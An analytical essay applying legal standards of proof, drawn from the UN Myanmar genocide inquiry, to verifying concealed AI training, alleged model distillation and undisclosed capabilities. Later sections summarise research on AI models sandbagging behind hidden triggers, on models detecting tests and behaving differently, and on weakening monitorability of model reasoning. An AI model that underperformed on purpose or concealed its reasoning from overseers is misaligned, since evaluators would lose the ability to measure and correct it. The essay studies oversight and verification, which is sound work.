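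None of these surveys covered UN investigators or international judges. The closest American equivalent to the mission's "reasonable grounds" is probable cause, which the US Supreme Court has described as "a reasonable ground for belief of guilt". On average, the judges surveyed put probable cause at just under 50 per cent, so a finding at this level may be as likely to be false as true. They also disagreed widely, with answers one standard deviation either side of the average at 33 and 66 per cent. In the worked example, 60 per cent would meet the average judge's threshold for probable cause but fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

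The surveys show how judges interpret a phrase, which may differ from how they decide cases. The 2016 survey also used a convenience sample. Even so, such figures have influenced a case in Washington, D.C. A robbery victim identified a juvenile from photographs and put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. With no other evidence, the trial judge found the juvenile guilty. In 2004 the appeal court reversed the finding by two votes to one, relying partly on Simon and Mahan's survey. It concluded that very few judges, if any, would convict at 80 per cent, although about a third of the judges in the survey had given that figure. The reversal seems right, but comparing the victim's certainty with the judges' figures is doubtful. A witness's confidence is one piece of evidence, and the probability of guilt also depends on how often such witnesses are wrong and on what else the court knows.

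### Should anyone put numbers on proof?

The dissenting judge in that case, Michael Farrell, called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The US Supreme Court has said that probable cause can't be expressed as a percentage because it depends on all the circumstances. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, thought numerical probabilities were useful in investment, gambling and science but unlikely to help a jury. Laurence Tribe, a law professor, warned in 1971 that mathematics could overwhelm the other evidence at a trial.

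Verbal standards can also be misunderstood or fail to affect decisions. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 per cent, but 556 people surveyed by researchers understood it as 65 to 75 per cent. In mock trials, Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton (1985) found that participants acquitted more often when the instructions raised the required probability from 51 to 71 or 91 per cent, but changing the legal wording had no effect. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of such studies, came to the same conclusion, although an older experiment with 645 students found that different verbal definitions of reasonable doubt did change verdicts.

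A compromise is to treat the standards as ranges. Dhami describes research that compares "reasonable doubt" to phrases like "very likely", which have no single numerical value. Ranges fit the surveys better than an exact threshold would, but they leave borderline cases undecided.

High probability may not amount to proof. Suppose 24 of 25 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one stayed out of it. Any prisoner picked at random is 96 per cent likely to be guilty, which is above the average judge's threshold for conviction. Yet most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that basis. Ross (2024) uses this "proof paradox" to ask whether legal proof is only a matter of probability. The paradox is a good reason not to rest a finding on base rates, such as how often armies that burn villages turn out to be genocidal. It is less of a problem for evidence about what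 particular soldiers did to particular captives.

Some scholars think courts should compare the parties' accounts instead of measuring one account against a fixed percentage. Biedermann, Caruso and Kotsoglou discuss the dispute between the two approaches in *Decision Theory, Relative Plausibility and the Criminal Standard of Proof*. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that even the ordinary civil standard is a ratio between two accounts and not a threshold of 50 per cent. Comparing accounts works well when there are only two, but is risky when there are more. If a judge gives genocide a probability of 40 per cent, expulsion without genocide 35 per cent and punishment without genocide 25 per cent, genocide is the most probable account but is still more likely false than true. The Court's test avoids this problem because genocidal intent must prevail over all the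 reasonable alternatives together.

The most practical objection is that nobody can measure the likelihood ratios for a campaign like the one in Rakhine State. If each of the three ratios in the worked example could be half or twice the figure given, the probability of an intent to destroy could be between 53 and 99 per cent, even if the indicators are independent. Reporting 90 per cent as a finding would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. After the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman similarly criticised NASA for turning engineers' impressions into absurdly low numerical risks.

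The comparison is useful even if the ratios are very uncertain. Burned villages do little to show whether the intent was to destroy the group or expel it, while an order on how to treat people who were already leaving would help a great deal. Investigators with limited time and access should look for such an order before documenting another hundred burned villages.

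## Inferring concealed AI training from outside

Myanmar never denied that its soldiers had killed people in 2017, so the argument was about why they had done so. If states agreed to limit large AI training runs and one suspected another of running one in secret, investigators would have to establish that the run had happened at all. Nobody would have seen it, so they would have to infer it from traces that also have ordinary causes.

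Their task is easier than the mission's in one way. A breach of such a limit doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, and a training run happens on particular machines, where an inspector with access might confirm it or rule it out. Visiting Min Gyi could not have shown the mission what a general in the capital wanted. But a training run leaves no survivors to interview, and most people who know about a secret run work for the organisation hiding it.

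### What a site could have done

Several proposed agreements would limit the number of calculations, or operations, used to train an AI model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set such limits. The strictest is a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Two others would ban only runs above 10²⁷, a threshold a thousand times higher.

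Suppose the evidence points to a site with 100,000 chips. The H100, a chip made by Nvidia that researchers use as a unit of computing power, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the site could perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

At this rate the site would pass MIRI's limit in about seven hours, but it would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁷. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The H100 is twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, for example, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that most of the largest training runs use these. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI chips and data centres.)

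The calculation gives the most training a site could have done in those 90 days, but it doesn't show whether the site did any. The same chips could have spent that time running finished models for customers, which is called inference. If the maximum is below the limit, though, the site cannot have broken the limit by itself.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* makes such an estimate for a real site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It uses satellite images, company disclosures and information about the available chips to put the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts (MW). By the same arithmetic, the site could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Huawei doesn't hide the data centre, but nobody could tell from this estimate whether its chips train models, serve customers or do both.

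### Buildings, cooling and electricity

Large AI data centres look different from warehouses. Their chips give off so much heat that the cooling machinery extends outside the building, and they usually have rows of backup generators and a substation nearby. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the computers use, and from that estimates the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, it estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

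Like the mission's images of burned villages, these pictures show what is there and how big it is, but not what it is for. Cooling fans are about equally likely whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions, a likelihood ratio of about 1. Sometimes even the site's user is unknown, because AI companies rent chips under confidential contracts.

Satellites also miss small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on one study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. The MIRI draft would require registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold about 600 times lower. Koopmanschap and Barten also think investigators could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents,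 although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

A data centre's absence from a public list is weak evidence that it is secret. Epoch AI estimates that its list covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is probably not secret, since Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and is still expanding its coverage outside the United States.

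Electricity records can reveal much smaller clusters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100 chips and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power when they are closed. Parshall looked for buildings with an almost constant load among those that average more than 50 kilowatts, and found six in a sample of 796 measured buildings but only seven or eight in a nationally representative model of about 492,000. If the rate in the measured sample held for the whole country, about 3,700 buildings would look suspicious. Some would be cold stores, telephone exchanges or factories that run continuously.

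Utilities have used similar methods to detect other hidden loads. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering parts of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a data centre that pays for all its electricity would create no gap between the two figures.

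The pattern of power use over time is better evidence, because it is the only physical trace that bears directly on the main rival explanation, that the chips are running inference. Chips in a training run work in step and regularly exchange results, so their power use follows a more regular pattern than inference, where customers send requests at irregular times. Parshall cites research that distinguished the two at a facility's own meter, and reports doing so from further up the grid.

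Electricity data can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a smaller, permitted one. The difference between training and inference has also become less clear, because in reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when it serves customers. And a state suspected of cheating may not provide the electricity data investigators need.

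### Missing chips

Chips are easier to count than data or ideas, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. A UN brief (2025) therefore describes computing power as one of the most promising areas for verification. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million without a known owner.

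That is ten times as many as in the example above, but incomplete records could explain most of the gap. Small cloud companies, universities and resellers also own chips and have no duty to tell researchers about them.

The secrecy around smuggled chips does not by itself indicate hidden AI training, because export controls already explain it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China up to the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Even a Chinese cloud company that only wanted to serve ordinary customers would have had to hide how it got the chips, just as Myanmar's generals had reason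 to hide their orders whether they had planned expulsion or genocide.

The most optimistic estimate comes from Plan A, a scenario for a US–Chinese agreement that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mainly by using customer records and finding large data centres, which are hard to hide. The group assumes a cheating state would secretly use the other 1.5 per cent to train a dangerous military AI, and calculates that this project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

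This is an estimate of how much a determined cheat could hide, not of the chance of catching one. That amount is also large, since 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. With that many H100s, a hidden project would exceed MIRI's limit in under three hours. The AI Futures Project can accept such a gap only because it expects the declared projects to stay far ahead, so its estimate is little reassurance under an agreement that bans all large runs.

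### Whistleblowers as witnesses

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use

The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Satellite images are only a supplement. Much of the technical equipment does not exist yet or can't withstand a determined cheat, so the layers that depend on people are currently the closest to usable. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these layers are, because that depends on how many people know about the concealed training and how loyal they are.

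Leaks become more likely as more people know about a secret training run, as the forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* also argues. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the run within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent with 200 people (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and 18 per cent with 20. These figures are only illustrative, because the 1 per cent is invented and people in a close team don't decide independently. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so a secret project may need fewer staff than it would have a few years ago, which may make whistleblowing less reliable.

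*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, and interviews with researchers and people close to them. It also suggests checking financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals. It warns that AI research seems harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres take up much physical space.

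Unlike the refugees, an insider could know what orders were given. An engineer might know the size of a training run, its dates and who approved it, and might have documents to prove it. But an insider who sees a large job on a cluster may not know that the company declared it, or may mistake a long series of tests for training. A dismissed employee may also lie out of revenge, and a rival state may plant a false story.

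The mission's two-source rule for individual incidents would work well for detecting concealed AI training. If a whistleblower gave a date and location, power records from the same weeks could corroborate the account. Refugees who shared a camp could repeat each other's stories, but hearsay would not affect power records.

### A model that seems too good

The finished model can also be evidence of concealed training. If a company reports a small training run and then releases a model that seems to have needed a much larger one, investigators have reason to ask how the company built it. The company may have hidden a run, but it may also have found more efficient methods, collected better data or learned from somebody else's model.

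A similar puzzle exists on a national scale. Anthropic, an American AI company, writes that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence. Better engineering and smuggled chips could each explain part of why the gap in intelligence is small. So could distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher" model.

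On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The case differs from a hidden training run because the companies released their models openly and allegedly hid where some of the training data came from. No treaty applied, and distillation is not in itself illegal, although the American companies' terms restrict using their models to build competitors. But as with a hidden training run, the agencies had to infer, without access to the companies, how the models had been trained.

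### The accusation and the reply

In a joint advisory (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that disguised who was asking. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies also judge that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

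In February 2026, Anthropic had reported more than 150,000 exchanges with its models by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. It attributed the exchanges to the companies using internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Like a survivor's testimony, these records are first-hand. But only Anthropic holds the full set, and it competes with the companies it accused.

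The agencies' advisory is less careful than its confident tone suggests. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period, in August and September 2025. The first version of R1 had already come out in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or may have given the wrong dates. For Moonshot, the list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and build on, so using it is hardly evidence of theft. These mistakes are a good reason to ask for the underlying records, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

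The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Most of the reply defends distillation in general, and it doesn't address the alleged use of false accounts.

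AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review, published in November, of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train an Alibaba model further. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller models.

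Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and at least the official had an interest in the answer.

### What a reasonable-grounds body could have found

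An independent body applying the mission's standard of proof would have had to judge each claim in the accusation separately, because the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Claim | Main public evidence | Reasonable grounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers trained models on American models' answers | Their own papers | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax ran organised campaigns | Anthropic's counts and the advisory | Probably, after checking the account records |
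| Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI did the same | The advisory | Not without the records behind it |
| The Chinese government knew of the campaigns | The agencies' judgement that this was likely | No |
| Distillation is the core of the companies' strategy | The scale and sophistication of the campaigns | No |

The papers are the strongest evidence because their authors had no reason to invent a dependence on American models. The papers would probably meet a much stricter standard of proof than reasonable grounds. But they describe particular research projects, and none of them shows that a company used thousands of false accounts.

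To corroborate the campaigns themselves, the body would need to know whether the advisory is a second source or only repeats what the American laboratories told the agencies. If the agencies relied on Anthropic's data for Moonshot, the two accusations rest on a single source. The Court's count of destroyed villages raised the same problem because it came from the mission. Records from another AI company, or from a cloud provider that carried the traffic, would be better corroboration.

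Reuters found government documents that encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but none that instruct companies to distil American models. Officials who promote a technique probably know that companies use it, but that does not show that they knew about disguised accounts at a particular firm.

The agencies reasoned that such large and sophisticated campaigns "indicate" that distillation is at the core of the companies' strategy. Like the mission's finding of genocidal intent, this is an inference from a pattern of conduct, and it has a similar weakness. A company that used distillation as one helpful ingredient among many might also send millions of requests, because requests cost much less than a training run. The volume of data also doesn't show how much it influenced a model. Leading models learn from trillions of tokens in the first stage of training, so billions of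 tokens from distillation may be a small share, yet a few thousand well-chosen examples can matter a great deal in the later stages.

Better evidence would be an inventory of a company's training data, or a comparison of two versions of a model, one trained on the distilled answers and one trained without them. The companies hold this evidence internally.

### Inspection before accusation

If investigators had a right to inspect sites, they could start with weaker evidence. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 large sites host a forbidden training run, and that a test of power use flags nine of them along with 50 of the 990 innocent sites. Only 9 of the 59 flagged sites, about 15 per cent, would be hosting a forbidden run, so publicly accusing all 59 would wrong the operators of the other 50. Under the invented figures used earlier in the threshold formula, an inspection requires a probability of 10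 per cent and a sanction requires 80 per cent, so the test would justify inspecting the flagged sites but not sanctioning them.

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, including MIRI's draft, would allow challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site because someone suspects a violation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet.

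Inspections can also work without a specific suspect. If a secret training run is spread across many small sites, inspectors need to find only one. With 100 sites, randomly checking 3 per cent of the buildings that could house them gives a 95 per cent chance of doing so. In Parshall's more detailed estimates for the United States, reaching that chance takes, in many scenarios, about as many visits as the country's workplace safety inspectors already make, roughly 30,000 a year. That would be expensive but not unreasonable, although few states would welcome foreign inspectors on that scale.

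How much a visit can settle depends on whether the site was declared. At an undeclared site, finding a large cluster may be enough, because having it would already break an agreement that requires registration. At a declared data centre, the chips are already known about, and inspectors need to find out what they computed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way for an operator to prove that no undeclared work ran on a known cluster. A verifier would check that the records are consistent and that the operator could not have tampered with them. The operator has to install such a system beforehand. Without it, an inspector who arrives after a run has ended can count the chips but may have to rely on staff and surviving files to learn what they did.

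Inspection has risks that the example leaves out. Inspectors may see trade secrets or military work, and a state could invent a suspicion to see a rival's technology. Baker and colleagues recommend methods that reveal as little confidential information as possible. An agreement could also require some evidence before a challenge inspection, and "reasonable grounds" would be a sensible standard. On the public evidence, the claims about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax come close to meeting that standard. But no agreement gave anyone the right to examine those companies' training data, so the agencies could only publish their accusation and advise American companies on how to protect their models.

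A suspect might refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that others could then presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A refusal is some evidence of guilt, but suspects can have other motives for secrecy, and the presumption can go badly wrong. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years, but after the 2003 invasion American-led search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Baker and colleagues also mention the safer option of making refusal itself a breach of the agreement. Other states could then respond to the refusal without claiming to know what was inside.

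## Inferring undisclosed AI capabilities

An inspector who knew exactly what a cluster of chips had computed would still not know what the resulting AI model could do. Its developer might not fully know either, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it, and they choose which results to publish. An undisclosed capability is anything a system can do that its developer has not reported, whether or not the developer knows about it.

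### Capability, knowledge and intent

Suppose a company says its new model cannot break into well-defended computer networks, and a few months later outsiders discover that it can. An investigator would then have three questions.

| Question | Best evidence | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Tests of the model itself | Anyone with enough access to the model |
| What did the company know? | Internal test results, messages and staff | Anyone with access to its records and people |
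| Did the company mean to hide it? | An instruction to withhold results or, failing that, inference from its conduct | Seldom anyone outside the company |

Only the question of what the company meant to do resembles the dispute over genocidal intent. Testers who have a copy of a model can test its capabilities by running it as often as they like, whereas the mission was investigating past events, such as those at Min Gyi on the morning of 30 August 2017, that it could not repeat.

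An investigator has to establish that a company knew about something before establishing that it meant to hide it. Even then, the company may have stayed silent to protect trade secrets, check a surprising result or avoid advertising a dangerous skill. Any of these explanations could defeat a finding that it meant to deceive, because the test requires that intent to be the only reasonable inference.

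Unlike the law of genocide, rules about AI do not have to depend on intent. Lawmakers could require developers to test for certain capabilities and report the results, and treat failure to do either as a breach. An investigator would then need to show only what the model can do and what the company did about it.

### What auditors found with different levels of access

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, may have had poor instructions or may be performing below its ability. Researchers call the last of these sandbagging.

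*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging. Most of the researchers worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The idea came from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), an experiment led by Samuel Marks in which teams with different levels of access to a model searched for a goal that researchers had planted in it. Taylor and colleagues added models that were not sandbagging, so that the auditors could also make false accusations.

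A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to perform badly unless a hidden trigger appeared in the input. The trigger let the researchers prove that both models had hidden abilities. The red team also gave Oak and two of the three remaining models, which were all benign, odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages.

A "blue team" of similar size then had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained them. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, vary the instructions it gave them and examine their internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on a few correct answers. The table gives the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

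| Model | Truth | First phase | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its percentages, but that does not explain why it suspected the wrong models. In the first phase, it suspected all three benign models and one of the two sandbaggers. Its suspicion therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and should have made an observer less inclined to think a model was sandbagging, although five models are too few to measure this ratio reliably. The team had a list of things a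 sandbagging model might do, but harmless habits produced many of the same signs.

Monitoring the models' internal activity worked better than reading their answers. It correctly identified one sandbagging model across many tasks, but the harmless habits also set off false alarms. The blue team did not trust the method enough to rely on it.

Training was the most effective approach. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. The blue team caught Cedar this way but ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercises, where later analysis showed that it would probably have exposed Oak. Some benign models also improved after this training, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do can use the higher score either way,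 because it is the better measure of the model's ability.

Even an auditor who proved sandbagging would learn little about the developer's intent, because different causes could produce the same low score. Taylor and colleagues describe several. A model might avoid showing a dangerous skill for strategic reasons. A developer might cause the behaviour by accident, for example through a superficial attempt to remove the skill, or deliberately train the model to fool evaluators.

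The training method also has limits. It requires enough access to alter the model. Training on other kinds of task did not work, so auditors will not uncover a skill they never think to test. The blue team took its correct answers from a stronger model, but auditors of the world's strongest model would need human experts to write them. The red team had also planted the sandbagging, which may have made it easier to remove than a strategy the model had developed by itself.

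AISI tests leading systems before and after release, according to a UK government factsheet. An outside body assessing what a model can do with this kind of access is therefore in a much better position than the mission was.

### When a model suspects a test

Cedar and Oak responded to a trigger that researchers had planted. A more capable model may detect a test from ordinary clues. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading models showed some awareness of being evaluated and behaved differently during evaluations. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it detects a test.

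A failed capability test can be much weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill if capable models sometimes recognise the test and underperform. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without a dangerous skill fails the test 95 per cent of the time and a model with the skill fails 10 per cent of the time. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in favour of the model lacking the skill. If the capable model recognises half of all tests and fails those as often as an incapable model would, its overall failure rate rises to 52.5 per cent and the ratio drops to 1.8. A pass is still strong evidence of the skill, because the capable model passes 47.5 per cent of the time and the incapable one 5 per cent.

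Repeating the test may not help. If the model recognises this type of test every time, a hundred failures have the same cause and provide little more evidence than one.

Testers often learn that a model suspects it is being tested from the reasoning it writes before it acts. Developers also commonly use one AI system to review another's actions and reasoning while it works. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 interviews with experts to assess how such oversight was likely to change. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties this oversight depends on were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) described some as weakening "faster than we anticipated". A drop in the number of models that mention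 being tested is therefore not necessarily good news, because models might still have suspicions that they no longer write down, and testers would lose the warning.

A model can change its answer in the middle of a test and may leave no trace. A burned house in Myanmar looked the same whether or not a satellite was overhead. Officials did tamper with the evidence by burning bodies and bulldozing ruins, but the bulldozing took weeks and showed up in later images. The mission's interviews are a closer parallel to testing a model, because witnesses can also adapt to the observer, and the mission tried to avoid those who had already told their story elsewhere. Auditors could similarly keep their tests unpublished and compare the results with records of ordinary use, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested.

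### A finding from internal data

Some capabilities are hard to measure by testing a model alone. One is the ability to speed up AI research, which shows mainly in how fast a company's later models improve. METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, whereas the UN mission had no comparable access inside the Tatmadaw.

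METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not surprise it. The main published evidence is an index that combines many test scores:

- Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
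- Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Outsiders will find this claim much harder to judge because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

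Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The mission also kept evidence from the public, but it chose what to withhold, and did so to protect witnesses. In Anthropic's case, the company under examination made that choice, an arrangement that could let it remove anything embarrassing. Anthropic does not seem to have done so, since METR published a higher estimate than Anthropic's own public one. METR (2026) was also willing to contradict the company in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly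 because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

Access that depends on a developer's consent is less useful if the developer wants to deceive. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but METR acknowledged that its practices would not stand up to a developer who tried to game the review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the later assessment, urges the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A subpoena would also let a second body check METR's reading of the hidden evidence, much as the Court did with some of the mission's.

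### What Anthropic knew and what it published

METR's access also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

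The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

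A body using the mission's standard would have reasonable grounds to find that Anthropic knew more than it published, because the private document shows this directly, but not that it intended to deceive. The public wording matched the company's best estimate but left out the doubt, which can happen in a summary without anyone meaning to mislead. Anthropic also gave METR the private version, which a company trying to deceive its auditor would have had good reason to withhold.

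### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It made the statement in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

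The policy allows this because, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the threshold applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its test results, is dated the previous day. In it Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card's statement concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's whole research effort.

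It makes sense to act on expected progress because by the time test scores reveal an acceleration, the research behind it is over. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. So even a developer with access to every internal record can fail to report a capability because it has not noticed it.

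A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than an observation. Anthropic did not state which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Forecasts for future models were among the evidence it had redacted from METR's assessment. Meeting a safety threshold may bring criticism and extra obligations, which makes Anthropic's statement more credible, but a company about to sell shares may also benefit from telling investors that its research is speeding up. The mission also made a forecast when it warned in 2019 of a "serious risk" of further genocidal acts, but it published the considerations behind the warning, so readers could see which ones were weak.

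### What unreleased models reveal

Outsiders can learn something about a model they cannot use if its developer publishes results the model produced. Suppose a company publishes a new mathematical proof and says an unreleased model found it. Mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model. If the proof is correct and the company is truthful about where it came from, the model could do work of that difficulty by the date of publication.

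The published proof shows the minimum the model can do, because the company chose which result to publish and may be keeping others secret. The company may also have made the model look more reliable than it is by leaving out hundreds of failed attempts, the cost of the computing power or help from staff. One proof is therefore good evidence that the model can sometimes do such work, but poor evidence of how often it succeeds. It also does not show whether the model has dangerous skills in another field.

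Results from many models can reveal a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data on four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

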